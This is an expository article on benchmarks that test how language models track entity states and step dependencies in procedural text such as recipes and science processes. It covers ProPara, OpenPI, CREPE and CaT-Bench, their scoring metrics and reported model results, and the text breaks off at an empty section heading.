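# Benchmarks of state tracking and step dependencies in procedural text

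## Procedures, entities and states: the background

Procedural text describes the steps for reaching a goal. Recipes are the usual example, but driving directions, repair manuals, laboratory protocols and the plans that control robots also count. *Causal Reasoning About Entities and Events in Procedural Texts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also includes descriptions of natural processes, which nobody carries out. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built benchmarks on such text, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The systems tested today are mostly language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text and can therefore answer questions and follow instructions.

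*FABLE* (Pallagani, Aydin and colleagues, 2025) defines a procedural text as a goal, a finite set of steps, and an order on those steps that determines the sequences in which someone may carry them out. In driving directions the order is total, since each turn has to follow the one before. In most recipes it is partial, because some steps must wait for others and the rest can go anywhere. The sentences on the page follow one permitted sequence, chosen by the writer.

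### Why reading each sentence is not enough

An entity is a thing the procedure acts on, such as an egg, a truck or the position of a car on its route. Its state is whatever is true of it at a given point, such as whether it exists, where it is and what condition it is in. State tracking means working out the state after each step. Some researchers, including Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, call this entity tracking.

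Procedures rarely describe states explicitly. Zhang and colleagues note that adding water to a pan of hot oil makes a sizzling sound but heating an empty pan does not, so predicting the sound requires knowing what earlier steps put in the pan. Rajaby Faghihi, Kordjamshidi and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text*, list several further difficulties, mostly with examples from science texts. A single sentence can report two opposite changes, such as the disappearance of oxygen and the formation of carbon dioxide. A step may be a fragment such as "is buried in mud", whose subject is in an earlier sentence. If magma rises to the surface and then cools to form lava, a reader must infer that the lava is at the surface, because the sentence that introduces it gives no location. When a body decomposes, the bones stay behind in the sediment, which a reader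 can know only from common sense.

Some constraints can also be identified only by reading several sentences together. An entity destroyed in one step cannot move in the next, so two readings that are each plausible alone may be impossible together. The relevant steps need not be adjacent. In the arithmetic procedures of *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a step may require a value that the model had to compute several steps earlier.

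### An omelette in five steps

A short recipe is enough to show most of this. The goal is a cheese omelette, and the steps are:

1. Whisk the eggs with the milk.
2. Melt butter in a pan.
3. Pour the egg mixture into the pan.
4. Grate the cheese.
5. Sprinkle on the cheese and fold.

The table gives the state of six entities before the recipe starts and after each step. A dash means the entity does not exist at that point. The labels in brackets show whether a step creates, modifies or consumes an entity, the three kinds of change that Pallagani and colleagues record.

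| | Eggs | Milk | Egg mixture | Butter | Cheese | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | whole | separate | – | solid | in a block | – |
| After 1 | – (consumed) | – (consumed) | in a bowl (created) | solid | in a block | – |
| After 2 | – | – | in a bowl | melted, in pan (modified) | in a block | – |
| After 3 | – | – | in pan (modified) | melted, in pan | in a block | – |
| After 4 | – | – | in pan | melted, in pan | grated (modified) | – |
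| After 5 | – | – | – (consumed) | melted, in pan | – (consumed) | folded, in pan (created) |

A procedure with five steps has six states, because the state after one step is also the state before the next. *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (2022) defines the task this way, so that states and changes determine each other. For example, if the egg mixture does not exist before step 1 and is in a bowl afterwards, then step 1 created it.

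Some cells in the table are judgment calls. Part of the butter surely ends up in the omelette, so another annotator might mark it as consumed at step 5. Grating could equally well count as consuming a block and creating a heap of shreds. The recipe also doesn't mention cracking the eggs or turning on the heat, but the table's entries depend on both having happened.

The other half of understanding a recipe is knowing which steps have to wait for which. Step B depends on step A if B cannot be done properly unless A has been done first. In the omelette there are four direct dependencies:

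```
1 whisk eggs ──┐
               ├─> 3 pour into pan ──┐
2 melt butter ─┘                     ├─> 5 add cheese and fold
4 grate cheese ──────────────────────┘
```

The drawing leaves out the arrow from 1 to 5 because the arrows through 3 already imply it. *proScript* (Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,414 everyday procedures, also leaves implied arrows out of its graphs. But questions about dependence usually include indirect links. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats two steps as dependent if and only if a path of arrows leads from one to the other. By that rule, six of the omelette's ten pairs of steps are dependent: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 3 and 5, 4 and 5, and indirectly 1 and 5, and 2 and 5. The other four are independent: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. Step 4 comes after step 3 on the page, but the cook could just as well grate the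 cheese before touching an egg.

An order of the steps is valid if it respects every dependency. Five steps can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Step 5 depends on all the others, directly or indirectly, so it has to come last, which leaves 24 arrangements of the first four. Step 3 has to come after both 1 and 2, which happens in a third of those arrangements because each of the three steps comes last among them equally often. The recipe therefore has 8 valid orders.

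That number depends on the arrows, so whoever draws the graph decides, within limits, what counts as a mistake. Someone who thinks a dry pan will do could delete the arrow from 2 to 3. Step 2 could then go anywhere, even after the fold, and the count would rise to 15.

### Actions with preconditions and effects

Research on automated planning has a stricter way of writing steps down, and it is older than any of the benchmarks. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described each action by its name, its preconditions and its effects. The preconditions are what must be true before the action can be done. The effects consist of a list of facts to add to the description of the world and a list of facts to delete from it. Step 3 of the omelette, written this way, becomes:

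- Action: pour the egg mixture into the pan
- Preconditions: the mixture is in the bowl; melted butter is in the pan
- Add: the mixture is in the pan
- Delete: the mixture is in the bowl

A state is then simply a set of facts. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, give the rule in the form that most current work uses. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if all its preconditions are among the facts of *s*, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Carrying it out leads to the next state

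*t* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means: take the facts of *s*, remove the ones on the delete list, put in the ones on the add list. After steps 1 and 2 the facts include the mixture in the bowl, melted butter in the pan and the cheese in a block. Both preconditions of pouring hold. Pouring removes the first fact, adds that the mixture is in the pan, and leaves the other two alone. Had the cook tried to pour straight after step 1, the butter would still have been solid and the action not applicable.

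An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as theorem proving and needed explicit axioms for everything an action did not affect, for instance that objects stay put when the robot moves. This is the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by adopting a convention that an action's description names only the facts that change, and all others are assumed to stay the same. Planning researchers kept the convention, and today's usual notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), relies on it. A planning domain is a small formal world that lists every possible action with its preconditions and effects. Ordinary recipes have no such list, so a reader has to supply both the preconditions and the assumption that the cheese stays in its block while the eggs go into the pan.

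Preconditions and effects also explain the arrows in the drawing. Step 3 depends on step 2 because step 2 melts the butter, which must be melted before it can be poured. Lal and colleagues give this as the typical reason one step must come before another, and add the case where a later step modifies or builds on what an earlier one produced. *Everything Happens for a Reason* (Dalvi Mishra, Tandon and colleagues, 2019) had already combined effects and dependencies by asking systems to predict both the effects of each step in a science text and the later steps that those effects make possible.

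### What the questions ask for

Most benchmark questions about procedures are of three types. Some are about the state of an entity, such as "Where is the egg mixture after step 3?" Some are about the relation between steps, such as "Must the cook grate the cheese before pouring the mixture?" Others are about whether an action is valid, such as "If the eggs are whisked and the butter is still solid, can the cook pour now?" The answers a benchmark counts as correct, called its ground truth, can come from human annotators, programs that parse the text, simulators or planning software.

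With a full list of preconditions and effects, anyone could work out all three kinds of answer. But a model that answers one kind of question well may not have that information. Questions about the relation between steps are the clearest example, because a model can do fairly well on them by assuming that steps must be done in the order they are written. For the omelette, this assumption gives the right answer for six out of ten pairs of steps, without any knowledge of the ingredients.

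### Prompts and chains of thought

A prompt is the text that a researcher gives a language model. It usually contains the procedure and a question, and sometimes a few solved examples. In one prompt, Zhang and colleagues gave the goal of washing sneakers and two steps (removing the shoelaces and rinsing), and asked how likely it was that the wearer's feet would get wet. The model can answer at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In this example, the chain of thought is that feet get wet if the sneakers are wet, and that rinsing has made the sneakers wet. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The extra text takes time. The reasoning model that Pallagani and colleagues tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1, took more than 20 times as long as the fastest model of similar size.

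### Scores, and what to compare them with

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance baseline, which is the score expected from random guessing. This baseline is 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on the four-option questions in *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from how-to articles.

A responder that knows nothing about a procedure can sometimes beat random guessing by always giving the same answer. On the ten omelette pairs, a coin flip gets five right on average, while answering "dependent" every time gets six. The fixed-answer baseline is the score of a responder that always gives the same answer to one type of question. In the driving directions of Pallagani and colleagues, five of the eight question types each have a correct answer that never changes, so a fixed answer for each of those types would score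 100%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Precision and recall make this sort of behaviour visible. For the class "dependent", precision is the share of the pairs a model calls dependent that really are, and recall is the share of the truly dependent pairs that it finds. F1 combines the two into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table works this out for three imaginary responders on the omelette pairs.

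| Responder | Accuracy | F1, dependent | F1, independent | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every pair dependent | 60% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Calls every pair dependent except 1 and 2 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sees the four direct links, misses the two indirect ones | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The middle responder labels nine pairs "dependent" and is right about six, which gives a precision of 0.67 with a recall of 1. It finds only one of the four independent pairs, a recall of 0.25, which lowers the macro average. Real models behave similarly. When Lal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for bare answers, it had a recall of 0.92 on dependent pairs and 0.19 on independent ones. Its macro F1 was 0.49, about the same as the 0.5 a random guesser gets on that test.

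Macro F1 scores still need baselines for comparison. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an event becomes more likely, less likely or equally likely after each step. On their development questions, random labels had a macro F1 of 0.262, always answering "equally likely" scored 0.297, a large GPT-3 model scored 0.350 and people scored 0.868.

Exact match, the strictest measure in common use, counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference. This is harmless for yes/no questions but less so for putting shuffled steps back in order, because more than one order can be valid. The omelette recipe has 8 valid orders, so a cook who understood it perfectly and picked one of them at random would match the printed recipe one time in eight. Rahmani and colleagues, who score reordering by exact match, note that an order that differs from the reference may still be a workable plan.

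They also report a softer score, the normalised edit distance, which gives partial credit for orders close to the reference. This score still does not distinguish valid alternative orders from faulty ones. Counting insertions, deletions and replacements, the orders 1-2-4-3-5 and 1-3-2-4-5 are both two edits away from the printed one, but only the second puts the eggs in a pan without melted butter.

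It is more informative to score the dependencies themselves, as Sakaguchi and colleagues do with precision and recall over the arrows of the graph. If a model returned the omelette as a plain chain, 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 to 5, two of its four arrows would be correct and it would have found two of the four true arrows, for an F1 of 0.5. Exact match on the order would give the same chain full marks.

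## Texts annotated by people: science processes and how-to guides

One reader made the state table for the omelette, using a few judgment calls. Some benchmarks get their ground truth the same way on a much larger scale. People read a real text and write down what changes at each step, and a model has to reproduce what they wrote. ProPara does this for science processes and OpenPI for how-to guides. Researchers have since revised both to fix problems.

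### ProPara

For *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted ordinary prose about real processes, because earlier datasets relied on machine-generated sentences or small simulated worlds. They asked crowd workers to answer prompts such as "What happens during photosynthesis?" with a sequence of sentences describing the events. Five people answered each prompt separately. The researchers dropped paragraphs of four sentences or fewer, which left 488 paragraphs about 183 processes.

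Expert annotators then listed the entities that change in each paragraph and marked the steps that create or destroy them. Five crowd workers per paragraph filled in the locations, each choosing a phrase from the paragraph or "unknown". The total of 81,345 annotations is exactly five times 16,269, so it seems to count each worker's copy of each table separately.

A simplified paragraph on photosynthesis looks like this. Dashes mean the same as in the omelette table, and a question mark means the text gives no location.

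| | Water | Light | CO2 | Mixture | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | soil | sun | ? | – | – |
| 1. Roots absorb water from the soil | roots | sun | ? | – | – |
| 2. The water flows to the leaf | leaf | sun | ? | – | – |
| 3. Sunlight and CO2 enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | leaf | – | – |
| 4. Water, light and CO2 combine into a mixture | – | – | – | leaf | – |
| 5. The mixture forms sugar | – | – | – | – | leaf |

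Dalvi Mishra and colleagues do not score the table cell by cell. They use it to answer three kinds of question about each entity.

The "whether" questions are about whether the process creates, destroys or moves each entity. With five entities and three kinds of change, this example has 15 yes/no answers, nine of which are yes. For example, the process moves and destroys the water but never creates it.

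The "when" questions are about the step at which a change happens, and they apply only to entities that change. Questions with several right answers are scored by F1. For example, water moves at steps 1 and 2, so a model that returns only step 2 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

The "where" questions ask what place something comes from or goes to. For example, the sugar appears in the leaf, but neither of the last two sentences mentions a leaf, so a model has to carry the location forward from step 3. An answer counts as correct if it is the labeled phrase or a part of it, ignoring small words such as "the".

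The table shows accuracy in percent on the test paragraphs, which cover processes that do not occur in the training paragraphs.

| | Whether | When | Where | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 51.0 | – | – | – |
| EntNet | 51.6 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 26.0 |
| ProLocal | 62.7 | 30.5 | 10.4 | 34.0 |
| ProGlobal | 63.0 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| Crowd worker | 91.7 | 87.7 | 63.0 | 79.7 |

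EntNet was among the best systems on synthetic stories about objects moving around a house, but on real prose it barely beat the fixed answer. The other two systems, ProLocal and ProGlobal, are new. ProLocal reads each sentence by itself, then fills the remaining cells by assuming that things stay as they were, much like the convention in STRIPS. ProGlobal reads the whole paragraph at every step. Most of its advantage is on the "where" questions, because in 30% of cases the sentence that reports a change doesn't say where the entity ends up.

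On the photosynthesis paragraph, ProLocal did not treat "combine" as destroying the ingredients, so the water, light and CO2 still exist in its table after step 4. ProGlobal correctly placed the sugar in the leaf but wrongly predicted that the light and CO2 were created there too. In a sample of 100 ProGlobal errors, 37 involved a creation or destruction that the text only implies. In one paragraph, for example, fuel goes into a generator, which then makes electricity, with no mention that the fuel is used up.

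The crowd worker row is an upper bound. For each paragraph, the researchers chose the worker whose answers agreed best with those of the other four. Even these workers matched the others on only 63% of the "where" questions.

### Corrections to ProPara

Some of ProPara's labels are wrong, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. One paragraph describes the life cycle of a frog, in which a tadpole becomes a frog and the frog's eggs produce new tadpoles. The original table has a single "tadpole" column, so its labels show the tadpole turning into a frog and then back into a tadpole. *ProPara-CRTS* (Ye, Obiso and colleagues, 2025) reports 789 errors of this and other kinds. In 198 of them, two different things shared a name. In 209, annotators had missed a change that the text implies, for instance that a larva ceases to exist when a caterpillar hatches. Another 81 were locations that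 were too general. If the label is "heart", for example, the answer "left side of your heart" is marked wrong because it is longer than the label.

Their revised scheme gives every entity its own name ("tadpole" and "new tadpole"), allows each entity at most one change per step, and requires a state for every entity at every step. They also removed 36 paragraphs that do not describe a process, such as one that lists the functions of the liver, leaving 452. In some places they reworded or split sentences so that the text itself distinguishes the two tadpoles. Higher scores on the new version therefore reflect both easier text and more accurate labels.

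The scores below are percentages pooled over the "whether", "when" and "where" questions. The middle column shows systems trained on the old labels but evaluated on the new test paragraphs.

| | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.8 | – | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.2 | – | 41.9 |
| MeeT | 54.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 |
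| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 59.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| CGLI | 65.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |

The prompted models were not trained on ProPara, so they have only two scores, one on the old test and one on the corrected test. MeeT and CGLI (from *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding*) are supervised systems, trained on ProPara's labeled paragraphs. CGLI gained 4.1 points in total, 1.8 from the corrected test and 2.3 from the corrected training data. MeeT gained 7.0 points, most of them from the corrected test.

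GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points is much less certain. It comes from a test of about 50 paragraphs, and the plain average of the model's scores on the three kinds of question fell slightly, from 39.6 to 39.3. Ye and colleagues also report a second measure, which treats all the changes in a paragraph as one set. On the corrected data, they give GPT-4o an F1 of 63.5 on this measure, but their precision and recall, 62.3 and 53.4, give an F1 of 57.5, so the 63.5 is best left aside.

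On the corrected test, GPT-4o scored 37.5 when given only the question, 40.9 with a chain of thought, 41.9 with a majority vote over eight chains of thought, and 40.0 with two worked examples in the prompt. All of these scores were far below those of the trained systems. On the original test, GPT-4o's best score was 40.2, below the 45.4 that ProGlobal reached in 2018.

The shortfall is nearly all on the "where" questions. GPT-4o beat ProGlobal on "whether" (70.8 against 63.0) and equaled it on "when", but got only 11.5% of the locations right, against ProGlobal's 35.9%. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers set up the test. They cut the paragraph off at the step in question so that later sentences wouldn't give away the answer, but the annotators had read the whole text. In the photosynthesis paragraph, a reader learns only at step 3 that the light starts at the sun, so a model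 that has seen just step 1 can't find that answer in the text. The required phrasing also makes the test harder for a model that has never seen how the annotators word their answers.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. It is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They made a single pass through the training paragraphs and adjusted only a small added set of weights. The fine-tuned model closed more than three quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and CGLI on both versions of the data. It also beat MeeT. *Order-Based Pre-training Strategies for Procedural Text Understanding* (2024) similarly reports that models first trained on tasks about the order of steps had a higher average accuracy on ProPara than the large language models of the time.

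### OpenPI: changes in free wording

ProPara tracks only whether things exist and where they are, which leaves out most of what happens in a kitchen or a garage, such as things getting hot, wet, dirty or loose. Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*, estimated that the attributes used in ProPara and an earlier recipe dataset together cover about 40% of the changes people mention when they describe a how-to guide. Their dataset, OpenPI, therefore has no fixed list of entities, attributes or values.

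They took 810 articles from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides that also supplies texts for tests of step reordering. For each step, crowd workers wrote up to six changes, each as a tuple: the entity, the attribute that changes, its value before and its value after. One article explains how to keep car windows free of fog by rubbing them with a potato. For the step of cutting the potato in half, the annotations include:

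| Entity | Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| potato | shape | whole | half |
| knife | cleanness | clean | dirty |
| knife | wetness | dry | moist |

About 40% of the entities in the annotations are missing from the text, such as a knife that the step never mentions. Other workers then voted on each change, and the researchers kept the 29,928 of 33,065 that a majority accepted. A judge asked to look for omissions added only 8.5%.

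The best model at the time was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which the researchers fine-tuned on OpenPI. Its F1 was 16.1% when measured with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. The same output had an F1 of 4.3% when predictions had to match the annotation exactly, and 32.4% with ROUGE, a more lenient measure of overlap in wording. The highest of these scores is more than seven times the lowest.

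| Annotators wrote | GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| stability of boat: rocking, then steadied | stability of craft: wobbling, then steady |
| loser: alive, then dead | rider: alive, then killed |
| wetness of potatoes: wet, then dry | state of potatoes: wet, then dry |

A reader would accept all three, since the loser and the rider are the same person in that text, but exact match gives each a score of zero. In the boat example, the two versions have four content words each and share only "stability", so a simple count of common words gives a fully correct answer 0.25. ProPara mostly avoids this problem because its locations must be phrases from the paragraph.

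Differences in wording explain only part of GPT-2's low score. Tandon and colleagues also marked about 200 predictions by hand, and their marks were only about 10% higher than the BLEU scores, so most of GPT-2's errors were real mistakes.

### Repairs to OpenPI

Some of the labels were faulty. *Understand the Dynamic World* (2023) lists misspellings such as "skiier" and tuples with the entity missing. Wu, Li and Ji (2023) found bigger problems in *OpenPI-C*. About 15% of the texts were not procedures. One, for example, gives tips in no particular order for making a train commute more enjoyable. About 32% of the state changes could not be reliably inferred from the text. For example, in a guide to improving your aim, the annotation for keeping the hand still records that the lungs go from full to empty.

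More than half of OpenPI's changes came from workers who could also see a picture of the step. That might explain some of the 32%, though GPT-2, which was given only text, did slightly better on the changes from these workers than on the rest. Wu and colleagues had crowd workers filter the data, which cut the training set from 23,900 changes to 13,800. They then trained the same model on each version and checked its output for 50 procedures by hand. The output contained 749 invented changes after training on the original data and 393 after training on the filtered data.

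They also found that OpenPI's scoring rewards repetition. The original method compares each predicted change with the most similar annotated change, so a model that states one correct change in three ways gets credit three times. Their replacement method groups near-duplicate predictions and pairs each group with at most one group of annotations. Under ROUGE, this lowered their baseline model's score from 41.9 to 35.4. Because wording is free, a correct paraphrase can score too low and a repetitive list too high.

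Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) addressed the paraphrases in *OPENPI2.0* by using ChatGPT to group different names for the same thing, such as "coffee maker" and "espresso machine", in the 55 procedures of the development set. They then had it add other synonyms that a model might reasonably use. Compared with groups that people made by hand, ChatGPT's groups had an F1 of 0.89 for attributes but only 0.50 for entities. Of the synonyms it added for attributes, 59% were correct.

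They also split the task so that a model first names the attributes that change and then, given the right attributes, supplies their values before and after. The first two columns below show F1 before and after adding the synonyms.

| | Attributes that change, whole procedure | Attributes that change, each step | Values (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.151 → 0.249 | 0.025 → 0.039 | 0.074 |
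| text-davinci-003 | 0.362 → 0.450 | 0.130 → 0.155 | 0.225 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.129 → 0.174 | 0.045 → 0.060 | 0.102 |

The synonyms raised every F1 score, but the step-by-step scores stayed very low. Zhang and colleagues then read the step-by-step output for 20 procedures. They judged 585 of the 705 changing attributes predicted by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to be correct, and counted 383 that it had missed. This gives a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.70, more than four times the 0.155 from automatic matching. People who read a model's answers before judging them may be generous, but a difference this large suggests that automatic matching, even with synonyms, measures agreement in vocabulary more than knowledge of what changed.

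Softer automatic measures have the opposite fault. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003 the same score of 0.798 on the step-by-step task, although their exact F1 scores differed by a factor of five.

OpenPI2.0 also rates each entity's salience, or how much it matters, from 5 (the procedure or step is impossible without it) down to 0 (irrelevant). The ratings are meant to reduce what a model has to track by letting it follow only a few important entities.

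### Causal questions: WIQA and CREPE

Two further benchmarks test whether a model can use states to reason about causes. *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) contains 40,695 multiple-choice questions, based on paragraphs from ProPara, about how a change would affect an outcome, for example whether stronger wind would lead to more erosion of a beach, less, or neither. BERT, a language model from 2018, answered 73.8% of questions correctly after fine-tuning, and people answered 96.3% correctly.

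CREPE is the benchmark of 183 procedures that includes the question about wet feet and sneakers. Most plain-English prompts scored near chance on it. Zhang and colleagues did better by writing each procedure as a short Python program and giving it to Codex, a model trained on code, which reached a macro F1 of 0.591 on the test questions. Codex reached 0.722 when it was also given the correct entity states. This is good evidence that tracking states helps with causal questions, at least for a model that can use them. Listing the correct states in a plain-English prompt had barely helped GPT-3.

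Salience ratings helped less than the researchers hoped. When GPT-3.5 Turbo worked out changes to only the most important entities before answering CREPE questions, its score rose from 0.348 to 0.402 on the development set but only from 0.362 to 0.370 on the test set.

### No scores for newer models

There appear to be no published results on ProPara, OpenPI or WIQA for models released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent models with ProPara scores are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 42% for prompted GPT-4o does not indicate what a current model would score. Recent papers tend to use other tests. *Grid-Bench* (2026) cites ProPara and OpenPI as background but tests models in artificial worlds with explicit rules. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*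 (2026) concerns naturalistic stories and reports that some small models do better than people.

### Disagreement and prior knowledge

Human annotation is still the only source of ground truth here that covers what ordinary prose leaves out. Readers supplied details such as the dirty knife and the missing fuel, which nobody had programmed into a simulator. But readers also differ, and average agreement between pairs of workers on ProPara's locations was 0.67. Ye and colleagues had trained graduate students annotate a sample of 100 paragraphs twice under the stricter scheme. Agreement on states was good (0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the F1 between annotators for locations was 0.56. CGLI gets 55.6% of the "where" questions right. The two measures differ in detail, so the comparison is rough, but a much higher score on locations might mostly show that a system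 has learned one group of annotators' habits.

Inconsistent labels complicate the comparison between prompted and trained models. The original annotators sometimes recorded an animal's death as destroying it and sometimes as no change, because the body remains. Both readings are sensible. A system trained on hundreds of labeled paragraphs can pick up whichever convention is more common, while a prompted model has to guess. Some of the 20-odd points between GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama probably come from conventions of this kind, but nobody has measured how many.

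Salience is even harder to agree on. Two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 for an entity's importance to a whole procedure and 0.58 for its importance to a single step. In a guide called "Defeat a Thug", one expert gave the person who defeats the thug a 5, because nothing can happen without an actor, and the other gave a 1, because every procedure has an actor.

A model may also answer from what it learned in pretraining rather than from the text. Tandon and colleagues tested this on WIQA by training and testing BERT with the paragraphs removed. BERT still got 62.4% right, compared with 30.7% for always giving the most common answer. Including the paragraphs added only 11 points, with large gains on topics such as pollination and very small ones on DNA replication. Photosynthesis and erosion are common textbook topics, so a language model's pretraining data can cover the test processes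 even though ProPara's training set excludes them.

The overlap could be more direct for OpenPI. Its procedures are public web pages, and the annotations have been free to download since 2020, so a later model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. None of the studies of these datasets checks for that.

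## Which recipe steps depend on which

For ProPara and OpenPI, annotators recorded what each step changes. Other annotators have instead drawn arrows between steps, which provide a ground truth for whether one step has to wait for another. The best-known collection of this kind is the Recipe Flow Graph Corpus, 300 English recipes that Yoko Yamakata and two colleagues published in 2020. Its arrows connect individual actions within each recipe. Lal and colleagues used these arrows to work out which whole steps depend on which, and built CaT-Bench from those dependencies.

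### From recipe graph to question

Indirect links count as dependence, as they did for the omelette. Each pair of steps gives two yes/no questions: must the earlier step happen before the later one, and must the later step happen after the earlier one? Both questions always have the same answer. The ten pairs of steps in the omelette recipe would give 20 questions, and the answer to 12 of them would be "yes".

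The researchers dropped independent pairs until "yes" and "no" answers were equally common, which left 2,840 questions on 57 recipes. Their introduction gives a total of 4,260 without explaining the difference. The extra 1,420 equals the number of questions about independent pairs, which they asked again with the two steps swapped in the recipe, so the larger figure probably includes those repeats. *Dataset Card for CaT-Bench*, by Lal, Cohen and colleagues, lists 9,162 questions on all 300 recipes in the published dataset.

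Some of the labels are doubtful. Lal and colleagues illustrate an independent pair of steps with a strawberry shortcake recipe, in which step 7 is "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form" and step 12 is to beat cream until it begins to thicken. They explain that the sugar goes into the dough and the cream into the filling. But whipped cream forms stiff peaks and dough does not, so both steps are about the cream, and step 12 should come first. The printed recipe is out of order elsewhere too, since the cook bakes the dough at step 9 and pats it into circles at step 13. When the two steps are swapped so that the cream step comes first, the benchmark labels the sugar step as not having to come after it, and most cooks would disagree. One example is not enough to show how common such errors are. Lal and colleagues do not report how well people answer the questions, so the highest score a careful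 cook could reach is unknown.

### The bias towards "yes"

The first results, from 2024, were poor. Seven models that gave only an answer had macro F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.59, while random guessing gets 0.5. The best score in the main comparison was 0.73, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro when it also had to explain its answer. The table compares some of these results with always answering "yes". The third column can be calculated from the first two, because half of the questions are about dependent pairs.

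| | Dependent pairs found (%) | Independent pairs found (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Macro F1 | Same answer to "before" and "after" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.33 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer only | 50 | 69 | 41 | 0.59 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 92 | 19 | 87 | 0.49 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning then answer | 98 | 32 | 83 | 0.60 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, answer then explanation | 86 | 57 | 65 | 0.70 | 67 |
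| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 77 | 37 | 70 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer then explanation | 93 | 54 | 70 | 0.73 | 80 |

When GPT-4o answered only "yes" or "no", it was right on about 55% of the questions. Its F1 on dependent pairs was 0.67, the same as always answering "yes" would score. Its macro F1 was higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.33, only because it got a few "no" answers right.

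Most of the models had this bias, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro called most pairs independent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best answer-only score. Asking for an explanation did not always reduce the share of "yes" answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" 70% of the time with or without explanations, but its "yes" answers were correct much more often with them.

Lal and colleagues suspect that models use the printed order as a shortcut. The bias was strongest for pairs of steps far apart in the recipe, where models typically recognized only about 20% of the independent pairs. This would make sense if the models had learned that the last steps of a recipe usually depend on the first.

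Two other studies found similar biases outside recipes. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) had a model write stories from events with known causes, telling them in either causal or reverse order. The models tested judged what caused what by the order of telling. When a model first drew a graph of the causes and answered from the graph alone, it did equally well on both kinds of story, but the gain on reversed stories disappeared when it also saw the story again. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained Llama 2 models on sentences saying that one event came before another. The models then inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more often than expected by chance, and larger models made this mistake more often. The sentences mentioned the two events in random order, so the models were misled by the order of events in time,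 not by their position in the sentence.

The main CaT-Bench questions can't show whether this shortcut is the cause. They always ask whether a step has to wait for one printed above it, so a model that follows the printed order and a model that is biased toward answering "yes" give the same answers.

### Two tests of consistency

The last column of the table shows how often a model gave the same answer to the "before" and "after" questions about a pair. Even the most consistent models in the main comparison gave different answers in about a fifth of cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, gave the same answer only 46% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model can be consistent without being accurate, since one that always answers "yes" would score 100%. GPT-4o became less consistent when it had to explain its answers, although its accuracy rose from 55% to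 71%.

In the second test, Lal and colleagues swapped the two steps of each independent pair and asked the same question again, with the same step numbers. They meant this to catch models that rely on the printed order. However, such a model would answer "yes" both times, because the question is still whether the lower step has to wait, so it would also score 100%. This may be why Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models on the main questions, had the highest score here, 84%.

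GPT-4o gave the same answer before and after the swap in only 48% of cases. It answered "yes" to 81% of the independent questions in their original form, so it can have answered "yes" to at most 67% of the swapped ones. Its answers therefore depend on more than position. Some may have changed because moving two steps past everything between them can make a recipe impossible to follow.

### Explaining before or after the answer

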